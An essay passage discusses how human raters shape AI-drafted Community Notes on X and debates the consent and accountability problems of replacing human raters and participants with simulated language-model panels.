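On X, AI systems propose Community Notes, but human raters decide which ones appear. All the notes that the Community Writer submitted had passed its own filters, yet people approved only about 9% of them. Human control also has a drawback, because many of the rejected notes may have been accurate but received too few ratings.

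*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies Collaborative Notes, X's experiment with AI-drafted notes. Contributors rate each draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. The study covers 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editorial suggestions, but only 1% of value judgements and 4% of objections to the use of AI. People can therefore block a note but have much less influence over whether AI should write it.

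On average, the last version of a note had a higher bridging score than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Part of this may be chance, because X is more likely to replace a note with a low score, and an unusually low score would tend to rise on the next measurement anyway. After adjusting for the starting score, De and colleagues found that adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with a 0.085 rise in the score. That is useful when the threshold for publication is about 0.4, but the estimate comes from only 285 revisions.

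Only 1.8% of these notes were rated helpful and reached the public, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people alone and 14.1% of those written by AI alone. One likely reason is a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Raters of collaborative notes were also more polarised and more experienced than those who rated other notes. Still, 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so the difference may partly reflect harder or less popular posts.

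Users can't vote on every chatbot answer before it appears, but people can still control the model by deciding which raters the panel simulates, how to combine their scores and whether to release the trained model. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines for political parties on simulated focus groups. The guidelines allow parties to use these groups for internal brainstorming but not for a decision such as whether to join an alliance. The same principle would let a panel choose between two drafts of a wedding toast but not decide alone how a chatbot should respond to somebody in crisis.

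### The dispute over consent

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals and products that replace human participants with language models. The most common arguments for doing this were speed, cost, greater diversity and protecting people from harm. The researchers reply that better models may fix some of the problems, such as poor predictions of minority views, but won't fix others. Participation is supposed to give people power as well as collect their opinions. Real participants can refuse, withdraw, complain or report wrongdoing, and even a perfect simulation of them would leave the developer in control.

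Other critics add that simulation can hide this loss. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data make a dataset look more diverse, and of using such data to get around consent. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out that institutions may prefer simulated people because real ones are slower, more expensive or more likely to resist.

Defenders of simulated panels can answer that most people have no say now. Rater pools are small or selected for skill, and contractors follow the company's instructions. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats paid rating as democratic participation. Replacing the contractors removes little formal power and can spare people from reading disturbing material. But the contractors would lose income and the power to speak out. Simulated raters would never talk to reporters, and the public knows about the conditions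 on OpenAI's rating projects partly because contractors talked to 404 Media.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the panel itself. If a rater pool contains no elderly farmers, adding simulated ones may improve the answers farmers get, but it doesn't give any farmer a say. Agnew and colleagues are most clearly right when a developer claims that a group has approved something. Most people would probably be happy not to be asked about small matters of style.

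Defenders also argue that outsiders can inspect a simulated panel, because its members and weights are written down. This is an advantage over a rater pool whose influence nobody has measured, but only if the developer publishes the details and has to respond to objections. Inspection also can't show whether the model behind the panel reproduces a group's judgements accurately. Checking that requires judgements from real members of the group.

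Consent is easier to arrange for a simulated rater modeled on one person than for one that represents a group. A developer can ask a person for permission before fitting a rater model to her choices, and can delete her personal weights if she withdraws, although the shared functions would still reflect her data until the developer refits them. Nobody can consent on behalf of all elderly farmers, but a developer who recruits farmers to correct the panel can also ask whether they want a model to stand in for them, show them its predictions and let them challenge its weight in the reward. Agnew and colleagues similarly call for participants to help set the agenda, monitor their substitutes and have a way to seek redress.
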